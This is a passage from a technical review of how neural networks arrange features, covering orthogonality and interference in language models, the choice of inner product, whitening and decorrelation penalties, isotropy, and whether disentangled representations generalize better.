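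The loss could be much smaller if the decoder can use different vectors from the encoder. In the cosine example, storing only December and March is enough, because their curves are a quarter of a year apart, like a cosine and a sine, and a free linear decoder can compute the other ten months from them without error. With noisy data this is less reliable than the circle, which averages over all twelve months. Still, the layers of a language model are closer to having a free decoder, since later layers learn their own weights for reading earlier layers' outputs. Prieto and colleagues leave autoencoders with separate decoders to future work.

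The table applies the same idea to December and Christmas. It also shows what happens if the correlation disappears after training.

| Code | Readout | Error at a correlation of 0.6 | Error if the correlation falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store December, drop Christmas | Average for Christmas | 1 | 1 |
| Store December, drop Christmas | Predict Christmas as 0.6 × December | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| Same direction for both | Half of each | 0.4 | 1 |

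The free decoder recovers a good part of the benefit, but some of the separation is then only nominal, because deleting the December direction also changes the network's estimate of Christmas. The free decoder's performance also drops the most when the correlation disappears, so orthogonal storage alone does not keep a network from relying on correlations. Orthogonal storage helps only if the readouts ignore the correlations too, and then the network loses the benefit on ordinary data.

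Relying on context causes errors on unusual inputs. Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder output about 0.2 instead of 1 when given "Christmas" alone. It could not reconstruct "mbar", the abbreviation for millibar, without the words that usually appear with it, such as "barometric". A safety monitor that uses such a feature may partly be detecting the topics that usually accompany it, and could miss the feature in a new context.

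A network can also arrange features neatly without representing them accurately. Words still formed meaningful clusters when the networks explained less than 30 percent of their variance, because a network can learn which topic a word belongs to long before it can detect whether the word is present.

### Circles and coordinates

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels and colleagues, describes similar circles in large language models for months and for days of the week. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites this work as showing that some concepts are inherently multi-dimensional, so no single direction captures them. If so, it is wrong to require one orthogonal direction per concept. Prieto and colleagues object that circles alone do not prove a concept is multi-dimensional, since their autoencoder produced a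 circle by compressing twelve separate features.

They accept that some circles serve a purpose in a computation. A network trained to add numbers modulo 113 represents each number by sines and cosines, although the numbers in its training data are uncorrelated. Another network learned to give the compass direction from one American city to another, and its representations of the cities contained a map. Keeping only the two map coordinates in these representations reduced its accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing them reduced it to 22 percent. The features here are the coordinates, which can be orthogonal to each other. Treating each of the 1,000 cities as a feature and making them all orthogonal would require 1,000 dimensions for what the network does mostly with two.

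*Spectral Superposition* calls interference incidental when features share dimensions only because they rarely occur together, as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" may. It calls interference structural when the arrangement reflects a relation between the features, as it may for the days of the week. In the paper's example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a third axis. The two games are already orthogonal to each other, so a rule that only separates unrelated groups would leave this network unchanged. Making all five features orthogonal would require two more dimensions.

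### Interference weights in a trained language model

Overlap between directions also creates unintended connections. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured whether these connections help. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. They made its internal features readable with a transcoder, a wide sparse network that imitates the layer's neurons. They calculated the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every feature, output or attention score it can reach. These effects are called virtual weights because the model does not store them separately.

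The model has about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times as many as it has parameters. For instance, 16.8 million of them directly connect its 4,096 input tokens to its 4,096 possible outputs. These connections all pass through a residual stream with 256 dimensions, and only 2.1 million parameters determine them. Training therefore cannot set each connection independently, and strengthening a useful one changes others.

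Turner and colleagues scored each virtual weight on effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities change when the weight is removed. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. They define interference weights as those that are harmful or have no relevant effect. A connection between related features that improves predictions therefore does not count as an interference weight, even if it exists because the features' directions overlap.

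In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is harmful whenever it has any effect, but other parts of the model almost always outweigh it. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the strongest connections from the same token.

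Helpfulness takes a lot of computation to measure, so Turner and colleagues estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens of text. On average, 48 percent of the weights helped and 13 percent did nothing. Most of the rest were slightly harmful, though many of the estimates were too close to zero to tell whether the weight helped or harmed. The helpful effects totaled about 13 times the harmful ones. In each family of connections, the most helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

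Many of the connections were also unnecessary. Removing the least effective 70 percent raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms), compared with a total loss of 3.38. Removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07 nats.

These results suggest that training keeps harmful interference weak where it matters. They do not show that the model could work without overlap, because no edit to the model's actual parameters corresponds to removing a virtual weight. A real model without those connections would need more dimensions or different weights. The study also does not establish how many of the helpful connections depend on related tokens sharing directions.

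### The choice of inner product

How much two concepts in a language model overlap depends on the inner product, and training does not determine which one to use. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposed choosing an inner product based on what the concepts mean. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. For example, a word's language and its grammatical gender vary independently in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product makes all causally separable pairs orthogonal.

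To estimate it, they used the model's unembedding vectors. There is one for each token, and its inner product with the final activation vector gives the token's score as the next word. They assumed that if one picks a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept carries no information about its value on a separable concept. This leads to the formula

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀC⁻¹y,

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. It is the ordinary inner product after whitening those vectors. The assumption does not determine the formula completely. A different weight for each dimension would also be consistent with it, and Park and colleagues chose equal weights for simplicity.

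They tested the formula on 27 concepts, such as male to female and English to French, in LLaMA-2, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. Most separable pairs were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product and, surprisingly, also under the ordinary one. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, the causal inner product reflected meaning but the ordinary one did not. A penalty on overlap under the ordinary inner product would therefore affect the two models differently, and in Gemma-2B it would penalize concepts that are separate under the causal one.

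The choice of inner product can also hide overlap. In LLaMA-2, the directions for English to French and French to German overlap little under the ordinary inner product. They overlap strongly under the causal inner product, as one would expect of two concepts that both involve French. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Orthogonality has a fixed meaning only under the stricter versions, such as one that treats representations as the same only if they differ by a rotation.

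### Concept hierarchies

Some concepts cannot vary independently because one includes the other. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) asked how the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" should relate under the causal inner product. They require that moving the activations along the "animal" vector makes animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of a mammal and a bird. Each word's score changes in proportion to the inner product of its vector with the "animal" vector, so that inner product must be the same for every animal word.

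The vector for "mammal" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a part orthogonal to it, and the same holds for "bird". If the "animal" vector and the two added parts have equal length and are orthogonal to one another, "mammal" has a cosine of 0.71 with "animal" and 0.5 with "bird". Related concepts overlap strongly, but in an orderly way, because the overlap comes from the "animal" vector they share.

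An orthogonality constraint may or may not forbid this overlap, depending on how one lists the features. Every mammal is an animal, so one can describe the same activation vector as a single active feature, "mammal", or as two, "animal" and "what distinguishes mammals from other animals". The two features in the second description are orthogonal, and using that description doesn't change the network. Park and colleagues recommend this kind of description for interpretability research because they expect its features to be equally meaningful and easier to separate. But forcing "animal" and "mammal" themselves to be orthogonal would require the network to change how it represents them.

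They tested the theory on Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Moving activations from "plant" towards "animal" changed the log odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average. The log odds between mammal and reptile words changed by only −0.06, although individual pairs varied by about 1.2. As predicted, the difference between a category's vector and its parent's was nearly orthogonal to the parent's vector.

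Researchers dispute how much this orthogonality means. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the result is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, where unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal anyway. Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by replacing the parent with a random category, which moved the cosine far from zero. But subtracting an unrelated vector of equal length automatically gives a cosine of about −0.71, so this control mainly shows that the child's vector contains the parent's. The estimation method alone could produce this, because the words for mammals are a subset of the words for animals. A stricter test estimated each vector from a separate random 70 percent of its words. Orthogonality held for the real word vectors but not for shuffled ones, where the cosine was about −0.2.

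Even if related features do overlap in a model, the overlap may have little to do with how the model uses them. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the observation that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often in text. It proves that simple word embeddings built from such statistics separate broad categories first, such as plants and animals, then finer ones, such as birds and fish. The output vectors of Gemma-2B showed the same order. A model of co-occurrence alone, with no language task to perform, also reproduced the near-orthogonality that Park and colleagues had found. Nava and Wyart conclude that this organization may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. Finding related concepts close together in a language model is therefore weak evidence that separating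 them would hurt its performance.

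## What does whitening do to generalization?

Whitening removes correlations and equalizes variances, which differs from making features orthogonal. The results on generalization seem contradictory, because whitening a dataset before training can stop a network from generalizing at all, but penalizing correlations between hidden neurons has often improved accuracy.

### Training depends on inner products between inputs

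*Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) explains the harmful case mathematically for networks with a fully connected first layer, in which every neuron receives every input coordinate. Let X be the matrix whose n columns are the training inputs, each a list of m numbers. The first layer computes Z = AX, where A contains its weights, and the later layers turn Z into predictions.

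Training by gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Z, a step of size η changes A by −ηGXᵀ. Multiplying by X gives the new activations:

Z_new = Z − ηGK, where K = XᵀX.

K is the n × n matrix of inner products between training inputs. It records how similar any two inputs are, but not which pixels make them similar. The later layers receive only Z, so their updates also depend on the inputs only through K. The same is true of Z at the start of training if the initial weights are random and favor no direction, because rotating all the inputs together then makes no difference on average, and inner products are exactly what a rotation preserves. So the network can learn only from the labels and K. Its prediction for a new input also depends on that input's inner products with the training inputs. The result holds for any loss function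 and any arrangement of later layers.

Whitening multiplies X, whose columns are the inputs, by a matrix that sets every nonzero eigenvalue of XXᵀ to 1. The matrix of inner products between inputs, K = XᵀX, has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XXᵀ. If the n inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least n dimensions, all n eigenvalues of K become 1, so K is the identity, or a multiple of it under a different scaling convention. Every input is then orthogonal to every other, so the inner product between two photographs of the same cat is zero, as it is between a photograph of a cat and one of a truck.

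Suppose a cat image is (1, 0, 0), a dog image is (0, 1, 0) and a new image is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). The new image has an inner product of 0.9 with the cat and 0.1 with the dog. A linear classifier trained from zero weights to output 1 for the cat and −1 for the dog learns the weights (1, −1, 0). Its output for the new image is 0.8, so it classifies the image as a cat. One way of whitening the three images together sends them to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The classifier then learns the same weights, but its output for the new image is 0.

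People usually compute the whitening matrix from the training inputs alone, so a new input can still have nonzero inner products with the training inputs, which allows some generalization. During training, the new input's first-layer activations change by a weighted sum of the changes for the training inputs, with these inner products as the weights. But if there are at least as many dimensions as training inputs, the later layers learn nothing from how the training inputs resemble one another.

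### Experiments on images

Wadia and colleagues tested these predictions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They trained networks on three versions of each dataset. They left the first unwhitened, whitened the second with a matrix computed from the training images, and whitened the third with one computed from the training, validation and test images together.

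Linear models and small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 performed no better than chance when the whitening was based on all the images and there were fewer images than dimensions. When the whitening was based only on the training images, they did better than chance but worse than on unwhitened data. Estimating the whitening matrix more accurately, from all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, improved the linear models slightly, but they still did worse than those trained on unwhitened data.

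Fully connected networks trained on whitened images performed 20 percent worse even at the largest dataset size, when images outnumbered dimensions by about ten to one. Larger datasets should reduce the harm, because whitening then has less effect on an upper limit that Wadia and colleagues proved on how many numbers about the inputs can influence the predictions. For 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 dimensions each, whitening lowers this limit from 7.6 million to 2.9 million. For 50,000 images, the limit falls only from 149 million to 144 million, or by 3 percent. The few numbers that whitening removes must therefore be unusually important.

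Whitening also hurt generalization in networks that do not meet the proof's assumptions. Wide residual networks begin with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and their initial weights favored some directions. They did worse on whitened images, even when images outnumbered dimensions. However, they started to recover at smaller dataset sizes, which suggests that an architecture suited to images can partly make up for the lost information.

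### Equal variance does the damage

Whitening rotates the inputs to remove correlations and rescales them to equalize variances. The rescaling causes the harm, because the rotation leaves every inner product in K unchanged. A network with a fully connected first layer and initial weights that favor no direction would therefore learn as well from inputs decorrelated by rotation alone as from the original inputs.

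A linear model shows why. If its weights start at zero and it trains in very small steps, then after time t it has learned a fraction

1 − e^(−λt)

of the final weight along a principal component of the data, where λ is the variance along that component. Suppose one component has variance 1 and contains most of the useful signal, while another has variance 0.01 and contains mostly noise. At t = 3, the model has learned 95 percent of the weight along the first but only 3 percent along the second. After whitening, both variances are 1, so the model has learned 95 percent of each and has fitted the noise along with the signal. If inputs outnumber dimensions, both models eventually make the same predictions. In practice, people stop training when the error on held-out data is lowest, and by then the whitened model has fitted more noise.

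This argument doesn't carry over to orthogonal features. If the feature directions are orthogonal and have length 1, the inner product between two activation vectors is Σ fᵢfᵢ′, where fᵢ and fᵢ′ are the values of feature i on the two inputs. Inputs with the same active features therefore remain similar. Whitening would also rescale each feature according to how much it varies, which orthogonality doesn't require. A feature that equals 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so if it is uncorrelated with the others, whitening multiplies it by 100.

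Second-order optimization methods, which adjust each training step to the curvature of the loss, have a similar effect to whitening. For a linear model with squared error, the curvature is given by XXᵀ, so a Newton step on the original data has the same effect as a gradient step on whitened data. Wadia and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network with the closely related Gauss-Newton method. The network reached a lower training loss but a higher test loss than it did with ordinary gradient descent.

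The researchers got better results by inverting (1 − λ)B + λI instead of the curvature matrix B. Here, λ = 0 gives the unmodified Gauss-Newton method and λ = 1 gives gradient descent. With 10,240 training images, values of λ around 0.5 gave lower test loss and faster training than gradient descent. At that setting, the method evens out progress along high-curvature directions but treats low-curvature directions, which are often noisy, roughly as gradient descent does. Partial whitening may therefore help generalization where full whitening harms it, although the proof doesn't cover this case.

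### Penalizing correlated neurons

Several researchers have decorrelated a network's hidden activations during training instead of whitening its inputs. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, wanted to reduce overfitting, in which a network does much better on its training data than on new data. They added a penalty called DeCov to the loss:

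½ Σ Cᵢⱼ², summed over all i ≠ j,

where Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between neurons i and j within a batch of training examples. The penalty leaves out the variances, so neurons may vary by different amounts. The researchers compared it with dropout, a standard method that randomly switches off neurons during training. The table shows accuracy in percent on images that the networks had not trained on.

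| Task | Neither | Dropout | DeCov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.2 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 77.4 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 38.5 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 45.1 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), Network in Network | 58.7 | 59.0 | 58.9 | 59.1 |

DeCov improved accuracy over no regularization in every comparison, although the gain on ImageNet was only 0.2 points. It also made the networks fit their training data less well. On CIFAR-10, training accuracy fell from 100 to 89 percent while test accuracy rose. Another ImageNet network, AlexNet, usually did best with dropout alone, which beat DeCov alone by about two points at higher image resolutions. Adding DeCov when fine-tuning networks already trained with dropout did not improve them.

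Cogswell and colleagues trained networks on images of two handwritten digits side by side, with a misleading correlation between them. During training, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9, but in the test the two digits were unrelated. Accuracy on the right digit was 96.8 percent without regularization, 97.4 with dropout and 98.0 with DeCov, a penalty on correlations between neurons. DeCov's gain over dropout was about twice as large on the right digit as on the left, which the bias affected less. Decorrelating neurons can therefore make a network rely less on correlations that later disappear. The experiment didn't test correlations that persist and are useful.

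Huang, Yang and colleagues (2018) whitened the activations in *Decorrelated Batch Normalization*. Ordinary batch normalization gives each neuron a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 within a batch. Whitening also removes the correlations between neurons. In residual networks, it consistently improved accuracy over ordinary batch normalization on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

The result depended on the choice of whitening matrix. The standard method rotates the activations onto their principal components, ordered by variance, and then rescales them. If two components have similar variances, their order can change from one batch to the next, which swaps the meanings of two coordinates. A four-layer network trained this way on MNIST did about as badly as random guessing. ZCA whitening avoids the problem by rotating the activations back after rescaling, so that they change as little as possible.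 Both methods fully whiten the activations, but only ZCA whitening improved training.

The constraint was also looser than full whitening. A small batch contains too little data to estimate the correlations between all the neurons in a large layer, so Huang and colleagues often whitened neurons in smaller groups. Neurons in different groups could stay correlated. They also recommended adding learned scales and offsets after whitening, and the scales allow the network to restore unequal variances.

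### Barlow Twins and VICReg

Decorrelation has a different purpose in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. A common approach is to distort an image in two ways, for example by cropping and recoloring it, and train the network to give both versions similar outputs. The network can do this perfectly by giving every image the same output, a useless solution that researchers call collapse.

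Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, prevented it with the loss

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ².

Here Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between output i for one version of the images and output j for the other. The first term makes each output agree across the two versions, and the second removes correlations between different outputs. After full training, the researchers froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its representations. The classifier reached 73.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.5 percent for a network trained with labels and 75.3 percent for the best self-supervised method in the comparison.

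In shorter training runs, accuracy was 71.4 percent with both loss terms and 57.3 percent without the decorrelation term. With only the decorrelation term, it was 0.1 percent, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Decorrelation was therefore very useful, but these results don't show that a decorrelated representation is better for later tasks. The loss applied to the 8,192 outputs of an additional network, the projector, which the researchers discarded after training. The classifier used the 2,048 outputs of the main network, which the loss did not directly decorrelate.

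*VICReg* (2021) introduced a similar method that replaces correlations with covariances. As *VICRegL* (2022) explains, it has one term that makes the outputs for two versions of an image agree, one that keeps each output's variance from collapsing, and one that pushes the covariances between different outputs towards zero. *Radial-VCReg* (2026), a more recent extension, gives the variance term for each output as

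max(0, γ − standard deviation),

where γ is usually 1. A small constant inside the standard deviation keeps the calculation stable. This term sets only a lower limit. An output may vary as much as training finds useful, so even outputs that satisfy both constraints perfectly need not have equal variances.

### Why learned activations are different

The transformation that whitens a fixed dataset depends only on the data, not on the task. It gives noise the same variance as signal, and the network has no access to the original similarities. A penalty on hidden activations leaves the inputs unchanged, so the matrix K that drives learning in the first layer stays intact. The network can satisfy the penalty by changing what it computes from its inputs, for instance by no longer representing the same property in two neurons or by ignoring noise. A penalty with a modest weight also lets the network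 keep a correlation that helps enough with the task.

Perfectly white activations can be ideal for a task if the network has learned them. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a layer with nine dimensions. The network could map all images of a class to the same corner of a regular simplex, the nine-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron. After rescaling, the activations would be white, with all images of a class at one point and different classes far apart. Whitening the pixels cannot produce this arrangement.

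Whitening works less well when a layer has many more dimensions than the task needs. In a white layer with m dimensions, each of variance 1, the total variance is m. The averages of c classes span at most c − 1 dimensions, so differences between them can account for at most (c − 1)/m of the total. The rest must come from differences within the classes. For ten classes and 64 neurons, as in the CIFAR-10 network that Cogswell and colleagues used, the limit is 14 percent. For two classes and 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.02 percent. DeCov avoids this problem because, unlike full whitening, it doesn't fix the variances, so a neuron that the task doesn't need can stay nearly constant.

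### Whitened sentence embeddings

Language models can turn a sentence into a vector, called an embedding, and researchers have often whitened these vectors after training. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) tested the effect of whitening with eight embedding models on seven classification datasets. They trained a classifier without hidden layers on the embeddings before and after whitening, and averaged the results over five whitening methods.

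Whitening lowered accuracy in 55 of the 56 combinations and raised it by 0.1 points in the other. Accuracy fell by an average of about 3 to 4 points for models with 768 dimensions, 7 points for an OpenAI model with 1,536, and 14 to 15 points for the three models with 4,096. When there are more sentences than dimensions, whitening normally loses no information, and the best possible linear classifier remains just as good. The fall in accuracy is therefore due to what a classifier learns from limited data, as in the image experiments.

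The results for LLaMA, one of the models with 4,096 dimensions, mostly fit that explanation. Its accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points on the four datasets with about 8,500 to 10,700 sentences, but by almost 30 points on two datasets with 5,956 and 3,777 sentences. The exception is the smallest dataset, with 1,513 examples. LLaMA lost only 5 points there, though its accuracy was just 72 percent before whitening. The datasets also differ in difficulty and subject, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

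Rescaling may also magnify errors in the embeddings. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) warns that whitening multiplies by the inverse of small singular values, which is numerically unstable, and that the embeddings of rare words are often far from converged even after long training. Whitening scales up a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 by a factor of 100, whether it contains meaning or noise.

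Whitening can help when no classifier has to learn from the whitened embeddings. One example is sentence similarity tasks, which compare the cosine between two sentence embeddings with human ratings of how similar the sentences are. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) reports that whitening improved average performance on these tasks. Forooghi and colleagues confirmed the benefit for BERT and also found it for LLaMA, but not for most models further trained to produce good embeddings. Whitening probably helps because a few coordinates with very large values can dominate the cosine, and whitening gives the others more influence. It also subtracts the mean, which can change cosines a great deal by itself.

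### Equal variance during fine-tuning

A representation is isotropic if its variance is the same in all directions, as it is after whitening. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, changed isotropy during training instead of afterwards. They fine-tuned three small language models, BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine language tasks with the loss

task loss + λ(1 − isotropy score).

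The score is 1 when all directions have equal variance and 0 when all the variance lies along one, so a positive λ encourages isotropy and a negative λ discourages it. The best λ was negative for every model and task. Discouraging isotropy improved the main task score over ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 cases, but by at most about 1.2 points, and many of the gains were within the variation between runs. Encouraging isotropy tended to lower performance, most clearly in question answering, textual entailment and sentence similarity.

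Rudman and Eickhoff cite an argument by Mickus and colleagues that isotropy conflicts with the tight clusters a good classifier needs. One reason for the conflict is the limit of (c − 1)/m, which is small here because most of Rudman and Eickhoff's tasks have only two classes (c) while BERT's activations have 768 dimensions (m). Fine-tuning also gives a model little time to reorganize what it has learned, and Rudman and Eickhoff accept that isotropy might be less harmful if it were imposed from the start of training.

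### Does spreading embeddings apart help?

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. They measured dispersion, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the activation vectors for different pieces of text. In several families of language models, dispersion in the final layer was higher for text that the model predicted better, as measured by lower perplexity.

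They also changed dispersion directly by training GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text with an added loss term that pushed activation vectors apart. After 1,000 steps, this lowered perplexity by 1 to 3 points, for example from 83.0 to 82.0. When they trained on both Wikipedia and computer code and pushed the vectors for the two kinds of text apart, perplexity on Wikipedia fell by more, from 166.9 to 155.2 in one setting. Squeezing the vectors together raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 83.0 to 101.7. All these models were early in training, so the benefit of spreading the vectors may not last.

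Dispersion and isotropy are different properties, as three sets of points in a plane show.

| Points | Average cosine distance | Equal variance in all directions? |
|---|---|---|
| Half at (1, 0), half at (−1, 0) | 1 | No |
| Evenly spread around (0, 0) | 1 | Yes |
| Evenly spread around (10, 0), with variance 1 in each direction | About 0.01 | Yes |

For a large set of vectors scaled to length 1, the average cosine between them is the squared length of their mean. Moving that mean towards zero is therefore enough to spread the vectors apart on this measure, even if their coordinates are correlated or have unequal variances.

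Rudman and Eickhoff tested an older penalty on the average cosine between activation vectors, which differs from the term that pushes all vectors apart only by a constant and slightly different scaling. The penalty moved the mean, but the isotropy scores stayed below 0.01. So Li and colleagues did not show that whitening helps language models, and their results do not contradict the finding that isotropy hurts classification.

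Nearly the same penalty had different effects in the two studies. In the fine-tuning experiments, it lowered the main score in 20 of 27 cases, although many of the changes were small. Those experiments used a penalty weight of 1, whereas Li and colleagues chose the best weight from a range between 0.001 and 0.5. The tasks also differed. A two-class classifier can place almost all its useful variance along one direction, but a language model has to distinguish tens of thousands of possible next tokens and may need every direction it has.

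Li and colleagues also repeated their measurements with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct directions a set of vectors effectively uses. Like average cosine distance, it was higher for text that the models predicted well. The Vendi score is the closer of the two to a measure of isotropy, so using dimensions evenly might help models predict text even if it hurts classification. But the score still depends on the mean of the vectors, and the study compared texts rather than models trained with and without isotropy.

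## Do disentangled representations generalize better?

In a disentangled representation, separate coordinates track separate factors, such as an object's shape and color. Researchers have long expected such representations to help networks handle new combinations of factors. A network that stores shape and color separately should be able to handle a blue triangle even if it was trained only on red triangles and blue squares. Most tests of this idea use images that vary in five to seven known factors.

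### The β-VAE

Most of these experiments use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image into a short code, typically of ten numbers. For each coordinate of the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the network draws the coordinate's value at random from the normal distribution they define. A decoder then rebuilds the image from these values. Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *Beta-VAE*, introduced a version with an adjustable weight β. Training minimizes

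reconstruction error + β Σ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²).

Each term in the sum measures how far a coordinate's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. If a coordinate has exactly that distribution for every image, it adds no penalty but carries no information. To carry information, its mean has to vary between images or its noise has to shrink, and either change raises the penalty. Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary VAE, and a higher β increases the penalty for carrying information.

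For a linear network, we can calculate the effect of β by hand. Suppose the reconstruction error is half the squared error, and each factor is normally distributed and adds variance V to the pixels in a direction of its own. The best network leaves a squared error of β on every factor whose V is greater than β, and drops the rest. If position has a V of 100 and rotation a V of 3, setting β to 1 leaves an error of 1 on each. Raising β to 4 leaves an error of 4 on position and removes rotation from the code. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves more generally that a higher β makes reconstruction worse but makes the coordinates more independent of one another, given the image. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes some networks, trained with β = 4 on images of a cube, that did not encode the cube's rotation and drew a cylinder instead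 of a cube.

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) trained a network on dSprites, a set of simple white shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation and horizontal and vertical position. As they gradually let more information through the code, the reconstructions showed only position at 3.1 nats, then size by 7.3, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. They think factors that improve reconstruction more enter the code earlier, and that these differences also explain why coordinates line up with factors. Each coordinate has its own independent noise, so the network can store position more precisely than size only if it uses different coordinates for them. If two factors matter equally, the network no longer has this reason to separate them, and in the linear example a code that mixes them is just as good.

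### Why unlabeled data are not enough

If size and color are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, then so are (size + color)/√2 and (size − color)/√2. A network that stores these mixtures can generate the same distribution of images as one that stores size and color, so no one can tell from the images alone which pair is the right one.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem extends beyond normal distributions. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every factor. So no method is guaranteed to find the true factors from unlabeled data unless it makes further assumptions about the data and the model.

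Such assumptions might still hold in practice, so Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They ran six methods on seven image datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each. The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random seed. Computing the scores requires labels, and they found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

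Stronger penalties generally made the randomly drawn coordinates less dependent on one another, but for most methods they made the means, which later tasks normally use, more dependent.

Locatello and colleagues tested whether disentanglement reduces the need for labeled data by training classifiers to predict the factors from the codes. They divided each classifier's accuracy with 100 labeled examples by its accuracy with 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. Classifiers trained on these codes were more accurate on dSprites and its variants, but this link was weak or absent on some other datasets. The link may arise because the scores partly measure how much information a code contains. Since the methods did not reliably disentangle the factors, well-disentangled codes might still reduce the need for labeled data. A longer version of the study,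 *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), concludes more cautiously that disentanglement does not necessarily reduce this need.

### Faster learning on visual puzzles

van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, did find a saving on a harder task. They built puzzles like those in Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and the network has to choose the missing image from six candidates. To do so, it must work out which factors stay constant along each row. The researchers trained 360 encoders without labels, and then trained ten reasoning networks on the codes from each.

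Early in training, reasoning networks with more disentangled codes were more accurate. This lasted for about 20,000 steps of 32 new puzzles each, so the "few-sample regime" extended to about 640,000 puzzles. After 100,000 steps, disentanglement no longer correlated strongly with accuracy, and reconstruction error predicted accuracy much better. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with a different kind of encoder and also found a benefit only at low sample sizes.

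This pattern fits the trade-off in the β-VAE. When the factors have separate coordinates, a later network can compare two images factor by factor without first learning to unmix the factors. With enough examples, the network learns to unmix them anyway, but more training can't recover information that the encoder discarded.

### New combinations of familiar factors

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested whether disentanglement helps networks handle combinations that never occurred in training, which is a separate question from whether it helps them learn faster. They trained several kinds of VAE on dSprites and on 3D Shapes, a set of rendered colored objects in a room, leaving out some images and then testing how well the networks reconstructed them. The easiest test left out a narrow combination of all the factors, such as small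 ellipses in one corner at certain rotations. A harder test left out all squares on the right side of the image, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. The hardest test left out everything on the right.

All the networks passed the easiest test and failed the other two, regardless of how disentangled their codes were. Given a square on the right, the less disentangled networks tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Even a decoder given the true factor values instead of a learned code could not draw the missing combinations. High values of β also made reconstructions less accurate on the easiest test, where networks with β = 12 tended to draw small ellipses as circles.

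Reconstruction may do little to make a network learn how factors combine, so Montero and colleagues also trained a network to edit images. It received two images and had to change one property of the first, such as its shape, to match the second. The network learned a highly disentangled code with β = 1, while networks with a higher β could not solve the task. The pattern of failures was the same as in reconstruction. The errors in the table are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

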